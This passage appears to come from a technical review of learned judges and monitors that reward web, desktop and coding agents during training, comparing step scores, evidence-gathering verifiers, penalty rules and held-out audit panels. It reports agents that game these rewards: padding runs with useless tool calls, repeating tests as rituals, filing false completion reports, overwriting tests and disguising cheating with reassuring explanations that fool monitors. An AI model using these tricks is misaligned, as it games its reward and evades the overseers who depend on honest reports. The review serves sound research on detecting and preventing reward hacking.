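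Small error rates also add up over many steps. Kim and colleagues gave judges a person's action and four rejected alternatives at each step of a task. GPT-4o with a checklist picked the person's action at every step in only 15% of WebArena runs. The 8-billion-parameter judge they trained did so in 85%.

### Do step scores improve training?

An inaccurate step judge can still be useful. When the SeekJudge researchers trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B to use the presentation program Impress, they got their best result by adding averaged step scores to the outcome reward.

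| Reward | Test success |
|---|---|
| Rules | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, graded run score | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, graded run score + average step score | 38.8% |

The step scores raised success by 5.2 points over the graded score alone, but by only 2.9 points over a simple pass or fail. Success varied across repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The 5.2-point gain suggests a real effect, but the 2.9-point gain could easily be chance.

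This reward still treats every step in a run alike, because the average changes only the run's total. In another version, the researchers also added each step's score to that step's reward, so a good click could get a higher reward than a bad one in the same run. The table shows how this changed test success, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Chrome | Impress | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
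| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 |

The average change over the six settings is −1.6 points. The two largest changes are in opposite directions, and both come from the operating-system tasks, of which the test had only 12. So there is no sign that this judge's verdicts were good enough to identify which steps deserved credit, though they did seem to help rank whole runs.

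He and colleagues got clearer gains with a different design. Their agent first browses live sites and saves the screens it reaches. At each saved screen, it proposes several actions, the judge marks each one correct or incorrect, and GRPO compares the proposals. Rewards never add up over a run, and an idle click is reinforced only if the judge accepts it and rejects other proposals for the same screen. The judge is also instructed to reject useless scrolling and repeated actions. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-VL-4B.

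| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Imitation of successful runs | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Rule-based step rewards | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| Learned step judge | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

The rule compared each proposed action with the one the agent had taken in a successful run, so it couldn't use screens from failed runs, and it rejected good actions that differed from that one. When both methods used only successful runs, the learned judge's lead on WebVoyager shrank to about two points. Most of its advantage therefore came from scoring more screens.

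A lenient judge also worked about as well as a strict one. Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70% of actions and GPT-5-mini approved about half, but the agents trained with them reached 36.6% and 36.8%, respectively. This fits the theory that GRPO cancels leniency when it applies equally to every action.

These results show that a learned step judge can train a web agent, but not that it is safer than a learned outcome judge. He et al. didn't compare it with GRPO on outcome rewards. GPT-5 judged whether the test runs had succeeded, so there was no rule-based measure of how much of the improvement was real.

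Web-Shepherd's gains are easier to trust because rules scored the test, but the gains didn't come from training. GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions at each step and took the one that Web-Shepherd scored highest, which raised its success rate on WebArena-Lite from 23.6% to 34.5%. Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. This use also gives developers a reason to want step judges that is unrelated to hacking, because a step judge can score an action before the agent takes it. An agent can't book eight plane tickets and let an outcome judge choose the best one if it can't return the other seven.

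### Steps that look diligent

An agent can still pad its runs when its rewards aren't summed. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each action, and training compared that score with the scores of other runs at the same turn. An action got no credit for later step scores, so the scores weren't summed over the run.

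The agent still learned to do too much. The step judge rewarded actions such as inspecting more frames, which helped at first. Later, step rewards kept rising while outcome scores fell. By the end of training, the agent made 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 for an agent trained on outcomes alone, and often ran out of its allowance before delivering anything.

The table includes a version in which the researchers reduced the weight of the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. Scores run from 0 to 1. A rule scored the choice of shots, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound and transitions.

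| Reward | Choice of shots | Sound and transitions | All four kinds of task | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.657 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Outcome + step rewards throughout | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Outcome + step rewards early on | 0.804 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

Each extra inspection could be sensible by itself, so a judge that scores actions separately can approve them all and miss that the agent is running out of time. A whole-run judge is much harder to fool this way, because a run that delivers nothing has obviously failed.

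In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in software agents. They divide each run into stages, such as finding a bug and testing the fix, and a language model helps decide whether the agent has met each stage's goals. They warn that agents may learn rituals to satisfy this judge. For instance, if a stage calls for repeated attempts at a fix, the agent can run the same test several times without changing anything.

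Their remedy is a second set of rules that can only take reward away. Programs check for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and other known tricks. A step that breaks one of these rules gets a reward of −1 or lower, but there is no bonus for following them, so the agent can't earn more by repeating harmless steps. After 30 training steps with these penalties, the agent solved 56.0% of problems on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Without them, it solved 49.4% and repeated commands 66.8% more often than the starting model did.

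They also limit how much the stage verdicts can matter. A successful run earns 1 from the outcome reward, and a failed run earns −1. The stage reward adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful run and 0.2 in a failed one. Before penalties, a step in a failed run can earn at most −0.8, while a step in a successful run earns at least 0.5. This protection is weak when every run in a group fails, because the outcome reward is then the same for all of them and a run can score higher than the others only by getting better verdicts from the stage judge.

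### Does a learned outcome reward make step rewards cheaper to add?

When a developer training a maths model adds a step judge to an answer check, the step judge is the first learned reward the model can exploit. A developer training a web agent with a learned outcome reward already has to watch for reward hacking, so a step judge adds less trouble. The step judge may not need a separate model, since SeekJudge produces both step and outcome scores.

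A step judge might also correct the outcome judge. In the false-report example, honest attempts would become the better strategy if step rewards penalized false reports by more than 0.175 per run relative to honest attempts. SeekJudge scores a false claim of completion at −0.15. Its reward doubles the average step score, so if the other steps are neutral, a false claim at the end lowers the reward by 0.15 in a two-step run and by 0.02 in a 15-step run. Both penalties are too small to make honest attempts the better strategy in this example, and the agent could reduce the penalty further by adding neutral steps before its claim.

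On the other hand, when a reward adds two scores together, the agent can raise it by fooling the weaker judge. The trailer-editing agent did this even though its outcome reward was good enough on its own to train a much better agent. Step rewards helped most on sound and transitions, where the outcome reward came entirely from a judge. This may not be a reason to use both, because those tasks were also by far the longest, and credit for individual steps should matter most in long tasks. The same model also judged the edits in training and in the test, so some of the gain may not be real.

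Using one model for both rewards adds another risk, because reports that an agent learns to write to fool the outcome judge will probably fool the step judge too. The penalty for false claims would then fade as the claims become more convincing. Zhao, Cao and Hu used different models for the two rewards, which didn't prevent hacking but made it easy to spot, because one score rose while the other fell. Still, sharing a model doesn't have to be disastrous. SeekJudge supplied both scores in its main experiments, and rules confirmed about two-thirds of the rise in its pass rate.

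None of these experiments trained the same agent once with only a learned step judge and once with only a learned outcome judge. The closest comparison is in maths, where *ScalePRM* analyses how models exploit rewards. With rewards from step judges, the model reached the maximum training reward within 50 to 100 training steps. With a judge of whole solutions, training went smoothly until training step 400, then suddenly collapsed.

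## What makes a learned judge harder to exploit?

Most of the defences that researchers have tested make a judge rely less on what the agent wrote. The judge may compare the agent's claims with screenshots, or inspect the website or device after the run. These methods reduce false positives on runs by agents that were not trained against the judge. Researchers have rarely trained an agent against such a judge, so it is less clear how well the methods prevent exploitation during training.

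### Writing the criteria before reading the run

A judge that reads a run while deciding what success requires may choose criteria that suit whatever the agent did. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, met this problem in early versions of Microsoft's Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks. The final version separates the two jobs:

1. A model writes a rubric from the user's request alone.
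2. It scores the run against the rubric using only the text record of the agent's actions.
3. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the best few for every criterion.
4. It scores the run again with these screenshots, which override the agent's claims if the two conflict.
5. It looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the cart.
6. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

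Because the rubric is written first, the agent can't add a requirement or persuade the judge to drop one. A closing message saying that the user only wanted the cereal left in the cart would come too late to change the criteria. Choosing screenshots separately for each criterion also helps with long runs, because the page that showed a cheaper box is highly relevant to the price criterion even though it may matter little to the task as a whole.

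The verifier gives a process score for how well the agent carried out each part of the task and an outcome verdict on whether the user got the result. If a login wall stops an agent that did everything right and reported the problem, the run gets full process credit but fails on outcome. A developer who used the process score as the reward would therefore have to make sure the agent didn't learn to give up at the first obstacle.

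Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, which contains runs by a small web agent, Fara-7B, and human labels for both verdicts. Microsoft experts labelled the first set of 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled the second set of 106. The table shows the outcome verdicts. The researchers also ran the two older judges with GPT-5.2, the model that the Universal Verifier uses.

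| Judge | Failed runs passed, first set | Successes rejected, first set | Failed runs passed, second set | Successes rejected, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

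Much of the improvement that Rosset and colleagues credit to the design comes from the newer model, which made the judge much stricter. Switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 cut its false positive rate on the first set from 45% to 10%, and running the Universal Verifier on GPT-4o raised its false positive rate to 36%. The design did make the judge better at telling successes from failures. On the first set, it raised Youden's index by about 0.2 over WebVoyager's judge, whether both used GPT-4o or both used GPT-5.2.

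The 1% is also optimistic because the researchers developed the verifier on the first set, over 32 rounds of changes. That set has only about 59 failed runs.

The second set wasn't used for development, but the table uses labels that the annotators could revise after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. They had first judged each run on their own. The annotators changed 34 individual verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. Against the original labels, the verifier passed 5% of failures but rejected 62% of successes.

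Some of the changes were real corrections. One annotator had accepted a search for the cheapest used Porsche until the verifier flagged a cheaper listing in the same results. But labels that people give after reading a judge's arguments aren't an independent test of that judge. They also make the older judges look worse, because when an annotator changes a run's label from success to failure, the older judges that passed it are now counted as wrong.

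The Universal Verifier's scores are further evidence that stronger agents' failures are harder to spot. Rosset and colleagues used it to rescore runs on three benchmarks that have their own learned judges. Among the runs it rejected, those judges passed 23% to 60% of Fara-7B's and 49% to 72% of those by an agent built on GPT-5. The rate was higher for the GPT-5 agent on all three benchmarks.

The verifier needed 65 model calls to judge a typical run with 47 screenshots, compared with one call for a simple judge. Rosset and colleagues didn't train an agent against the verifier.

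### Treating the agent's statements as claims

Screenshots taken during a run can omit evidence the judge needs. For example, the screen may look the same whether or not the agent saved a file it edited. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that can inspect the device after the run. It first explores the device to learn which apps and databases are present, then writes a rubric and chooses checks for each requirement. It can take new screenshots, read files, or query databases, but it can't change anything.

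The system labels every piece of evidence as attested or asserted. A file read or a screenshot taken after an action is attested. The agent's closing message is only asserted, so it can tell the judge where to look but can't satisfy a requirement. Surrounding software assigns these labels according to which check the judge ran, so the judge can't mistake a claim for a file. Fixed rules then produce the verdict:

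- A requirement is met if attested evidence from a lasting source, such as a file or database, supports it.
- A requirement is unmet if two separate checks contradict it.
- The run succeeds if all mandatory requirements are met, and fails if any is unmet.
- Otherwise the judge abstains.

In one test, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. A plain judge passed the run, but VeriCUA failed it after finding three new clips in the phone's media storage.

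Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with the plain judge, which receives only the request and the last screenshot, and with a script that a model writes for each task to inspect the device. All three used the same Gemini model. They used the benchmarks' own rules to determine which runs had really succeeded, and counted abstentions as failures.

| | AndroidWorld (phone) | OSWorld (desktop) | ScienceBoard (scientific software) |
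|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs passed, plain judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Failed runs passed, generated script | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| Failed runs passed, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Successes recognised, plain judge | 69.7% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Successes recognised, VeriCUA | 87.9% | 71.3% | 60.0% |
| Runs that VeriCUA decided | 82% | 78% | 70% |

VeriCUA halved the plain judge's false positive rate on the phone and desktop tasks while recognising nearly as many successes. The phone result is less certain because VeriCUA wrongly passed only three runs there and the plain judge six. On OSWorld, VeriCUA wrongly passed 28 runs and the plain judge 56. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 to mistakes in the benchmark's rules, so its true false positive rate there may be much lower. The plain judge is also a weak baseline because it reads only one screenshot, while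 many existing judges read more.

The most relevant result for training is that VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false reports that a task was complete. The judge in the earlier example accepted 45% of such reports, so they earned more reward than honest attempts. With a 20% acceptance rate and VeriCUA's 71% recall on OSWorld, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would earn slightly more by trying the task than by lying. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time would probably still earn more by lying. However, these false reports came from ordinary failed runs, and an agent that did nothing should be easier to catch because it would leave no new file or record.

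Abstaining also has drawbacks. If an abstention gives zero reward, the agent gets no credit for successes the judge can't confirm. A developer could drop those runs from training instead, but then a failing agent could avoid a low score by leaving the evidence unclear.

### Sending a second agent to check

A judge can also check a result through the ordinary interface, as a person would. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses two models to do this. A general model reads the request and plans what to look up. After the run, a second agent operates the phone to find the answer. If the task was to delete a file, the second agent searches for the file. The general model then compares what the second agent found with what the agent being judged found.

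This only works if looking something up is easier than doing the task. On AndroidWorld, the same agent completed 66.7% of the lookups and 53.6% of the original tasks, and the lookups took fewer than half as many steps. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of buying a book, where the agent has to search, order and pay, but the judge only has to open the order page. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged desktop tasks correctly 83.1% of the time but completed only 55.9% of them as an agent. That gap overstates how much easier judging is, because a judge that guessed would be right about half the time.

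Lookups also reduced false positives in ProRe. The published results imply that without them the judge passed 9 of 55 failed phone runs, or 16%. Adding lookups with a simple instruction cut this to 3, but rejections of successful runs rose from 4 to 9. With better planning, structured comparison of the findings, and repeated lookups, the full system passed 3 failed runs and rejected 3 successful ones.

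ProRe costs about 0.06 US dollars per run. At that price, the 43,200 verdicts in a typical training run by Yang and colleagues would cost about 2,600 dollars, nearly five times what they paid for GPT-4.1's verdicts.

Dai and colleagues did not train an agent against ProRe, leaving that to future work. They suggest that the agent and the second agent that checks its work could share one model, so that both improve together. This would save effort, but it could also lead both to make the same mistakes. For example, a model that mistakes a cart for a completed order while doing the task would probably make the same mistake when checking it.

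*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a different system with the same name, did train an agent this way. Its judge learns which checks to run and when to stop. For example, if the request is to add notes to every slide, the judge can fail the run after finding one slide without notes. Judges that simply followed instructions agreed with rule-based checks about 68% to 70% of the time, whether they used a 4-billion-parameter model or GPT-5.4. A trained 4-billion-parameter judge reached 74%.

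They then froze the judge and used it as the reward for a desktop agent. The share of tasks the agent solved in at least one of four attempts rose by 3.2 percentage points overall, and by 5.4 on multi-application tasks, which were absent from training. Rule-based checks scored these tests, so the agent hadn't merely learned to fool the judge. But the gain is modest, and it doesn't show how much of the reward during training was undeserved. The judge was also much weaker on the web, where it agreed with rule-based checks on only 62.75% of runs.

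### Does gathering evidence turn a judge into a rule?

In the cereal task, a judge that opens the order page reads the same record as the rule-based check, so a false report no longer works. In this respect, gathering evidence makes a judge more like a rule-based check.

A learned model still chooses what to check and decides what the result means. The generated scripts in Sun and colleagues' test show how much the choice of what to check matters. A script is a rule once a model has written it, yet the scripts passed about as many failed runs as the plain judge did. Some checked the wrong place because the model had written them without exploring the device. A judge that checks only for the right box would also pass an agent that ordered every box, just as an incomplete rule would.

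The second part gives the agent another way to exploit the judge if the agent can write text into the evidence. A file is better evidence than a closing message only if the file is what the user wanted. A saved spreadsheet is the result if the user asked for a spreadsheet, but if the user asked for a purchase, a saved "order confirmed" note is just another claim by the agent.

On AndroidWorld, adding access to files and databases to VeriCUA's view of the screen raised the share of cases it could decide from 45% to 82%, and the share of successes it recognised from 58% to 88%. It passed three failed runs with or without that access. VeriCUA was already strict with the screen alone, since it treated doubtful runs as failures. The extra evidence let it stay strict while rejecting fewer good runs, which keeps honest attempts worth more than false reports.

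However, in the AndroidWorld test the judge could read everything that the benchmark's own rules could read. Someone could have written a rule for each of those tasks, so the judge mainly saved the work of writing them. The harder question is what a judge can find where nobody could have written a rule. Several common kinds of task leave little for it to inspect:

| Task | Why evidence is missing |
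|---|---|
| Buying something on a live site | A developer can't let an agent place thousands of real orders |
| Finding the cheapest or nearest option | The better option may be on a page that the agent never opened |
| Answering a question | The answer is the agent's own text, and the run changes nothing |
| Judging a recorded run | The website or device is no longer in the state the agent left |

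The first row affects the cereal task directly. When the Universal Verifier judges a request to buy face wash on Amazon, its rubric requires the agent to reach the last step before payment and stop there. An agent trained under this rule would never create an order page, so the judge would have to rely on screenshots again. The run that stops at the cart would also be nearly correct.

When the task is to answer a question, a judge can at least compare the answer with the pages the agent read. The Universal Verifier caught an agent reporting a 6.2% improvement when the paper on its screen gave 2.8%. But if the task is to name the best hockey team in a conference and the agent checked only one of the two divisions, the screenshots won't show a better team from the other division. The judge has to notice that a division is missing or look it up itself.

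The advantage shrinks when the judge works from recorded runs without a live device. On WebArena recordings, Sun and colleagues' judge was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for CUAJudge, which uses a single call. In 23% of cases, Sun and colleagues' judge found too little evidence and fell back on an ordinary judge's verdict. It also used far more computation, at 150,000 to 208,000 tokens per run.

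### Adding rules for actions that can't be undone

A developer who can't write a complete rule for a task may still be able to write one for its most dangerous part. A wrong purchase or cancellation usually leaves a record, and applying the minimal rule in Im's customer-service study required knowing only whether the task called for a change.

The combination of rule and judge is harder to exploit when a run must pass both. In Huang and colleagues' maths experiments, passing either one was enough, so gibberish only had to pass the judge. If both were required, a false report of a purchase would earn no reward without an order record, however convincing it was. But requiring both also rejects more real successes. If the rule and the judge each reject 20% of successes independently, together they reject 36%.

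Written policies are a natural source of such rules. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) turns policies into programs that give an exact verdict on both the outcome and the reasons for it, and includes 14 reusable public policies. A developer could do the same with an airline's cancellation policy, and the program could then block a forbidden refund even if a judge had found the conversation helpful. This approach wouldn't help with a requirement that agents be polite.

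Combining rules with a judge doesn't protect the parts that the judge still decides. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a verifier that uses rules to check some parts of an agent's actions and a language model to judge others, such as the content of a message. Search tasks required only one action that changed anything. An agent in training learned to fill that action with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a general check on the style of the agent's output stopped the hacking in later experiments.

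That repair took little work and needed no retraining, but it came after the agent had found the weakness. The same researchers also test their verifier in advance by altering correct actions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict. This is a good way to find missing checks, but it wouldn't necessarily have found the code strings, because someone would have had to think of them first.

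### Retraining the judge as the agent changes

A developer can collect an agent's latest runs, label them and retrain the judge, rather than guess what the agent will try. According to Hu and colleagues, WebRL's judge learns from the current agent's own runs, which narrows the gap between the judge's training data and the agent's current behavior. Yang and colleagues' distilled judge, which gave stable training, also learned from such runs. Neither result isolates the effect of retraining, and Hu and colleagues still regard robustness under long training as an open problem.

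The main difficulty is getting the labels. In WebRL, rule-based checks on copied websites provided them, but on the live web they have to come from people or a stronger judge. If the judge labels its own training data, it will learn to repeat its mistakes. Each round also requires the extra resources that DeepSeek's developers complained about.

An experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) suggests that a retrained judge may protect against less than its developer hopes. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on examples from three of these runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe penalising cheating, the model never took up cheating and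 didn't learn to disguise its internal activity. In new runs that differed mainly in the order of the problems, the probe still suppressed most cheating, but the model learned to disguise its activity about as much as it did with a probe that had never been trained on this kind of cheating.

### Penalising suspected cheating

The probe is one example of a separate detector, which checks whether the agent cheated rather than whether it completed the task. Training subtracts reward when the detector finds cheating. Wong and colleagues tested this with the programming problems and two other tasks. In one, a medical chatbot could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, the model wrote biographies and could earn more by inventing facts.

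A detector is also a learned reward, so an agent can learn to fool it. Most training runs on the programming task still ended in cheating, whether the detector was a simple probe or a simple language-model judge. The model learned to surround its cheating with reassuring explanations. The share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29% when a judge was checking.

Wong and colleagues also built artificial detectors that had access to the correct answer but gave the wrong one at random 10% or 30% of the time. These did as well as or better than the real detectors, even though the real ones were at least as accurate before training. This is direct evidence that patterned errors do more harm than random ones. With the 10% error rate, they estimate that cheating earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, so the reward still favored honest attempts.

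Four language-model judges looked about equally good before training, but the more capable ones kept more of their accuracy during training. Asking the judge to reason first helped one model and hurt another.

Small penalties did nothing, because cheating still earned more reward overall. Larger ones suppressed cheating but increased the reward for avoiding the detector. In the most extreme setting with a probe, 40% of runs broke down and the model gave only wrong answers. Dropping suspicious answers from training, instead of penalising them, kept the model from disguising its internal activity, although it could still find kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start.

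Training on easier problems also reduced cheating. Without any detector, all ten training runs on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on easy ones. This fits the earlier calculation that an agent gains most from a trick when it rarely succeeds honestly. Using easier problems is one of the few defences that need no extra judge, but an agent eventually has to learn hard tasks.

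On the biography task, combining easier problems with a stronger judge and a lower threshold for suspicion reduced cheating by 86 percentage points. A similar combination with a probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points. No method removed cheating completely without some loss of performance. The experiments used only single-reply tasks and one small model, and the researchers knew exactly what the cheating looked like, so cheating would probably be harder to control in a web agent with many ways to cheat.

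### Checking with judges the agent hasn't met

Developers can also keep some judges out of training and use them only to audit the results. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robots, recommends having a panel of judges not used in training recheck the runs that the training judge passed, and reporting how many the panel rejects. The panel's verdicts don't affect the reward, so the agent can't directly learn to fool the panel.

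An agent that learns to fool its training judge may also learn to fool judges it never trained against. In Wong and colleagues' programming experiments, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the model learned to evade it. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A panel of language models would have missed much of the cheating, because the explanations that fooled one judge also fooled the others. A panel that includes people or a judge with access to the order records would be a better test, even if it could check only a small sample of runs.
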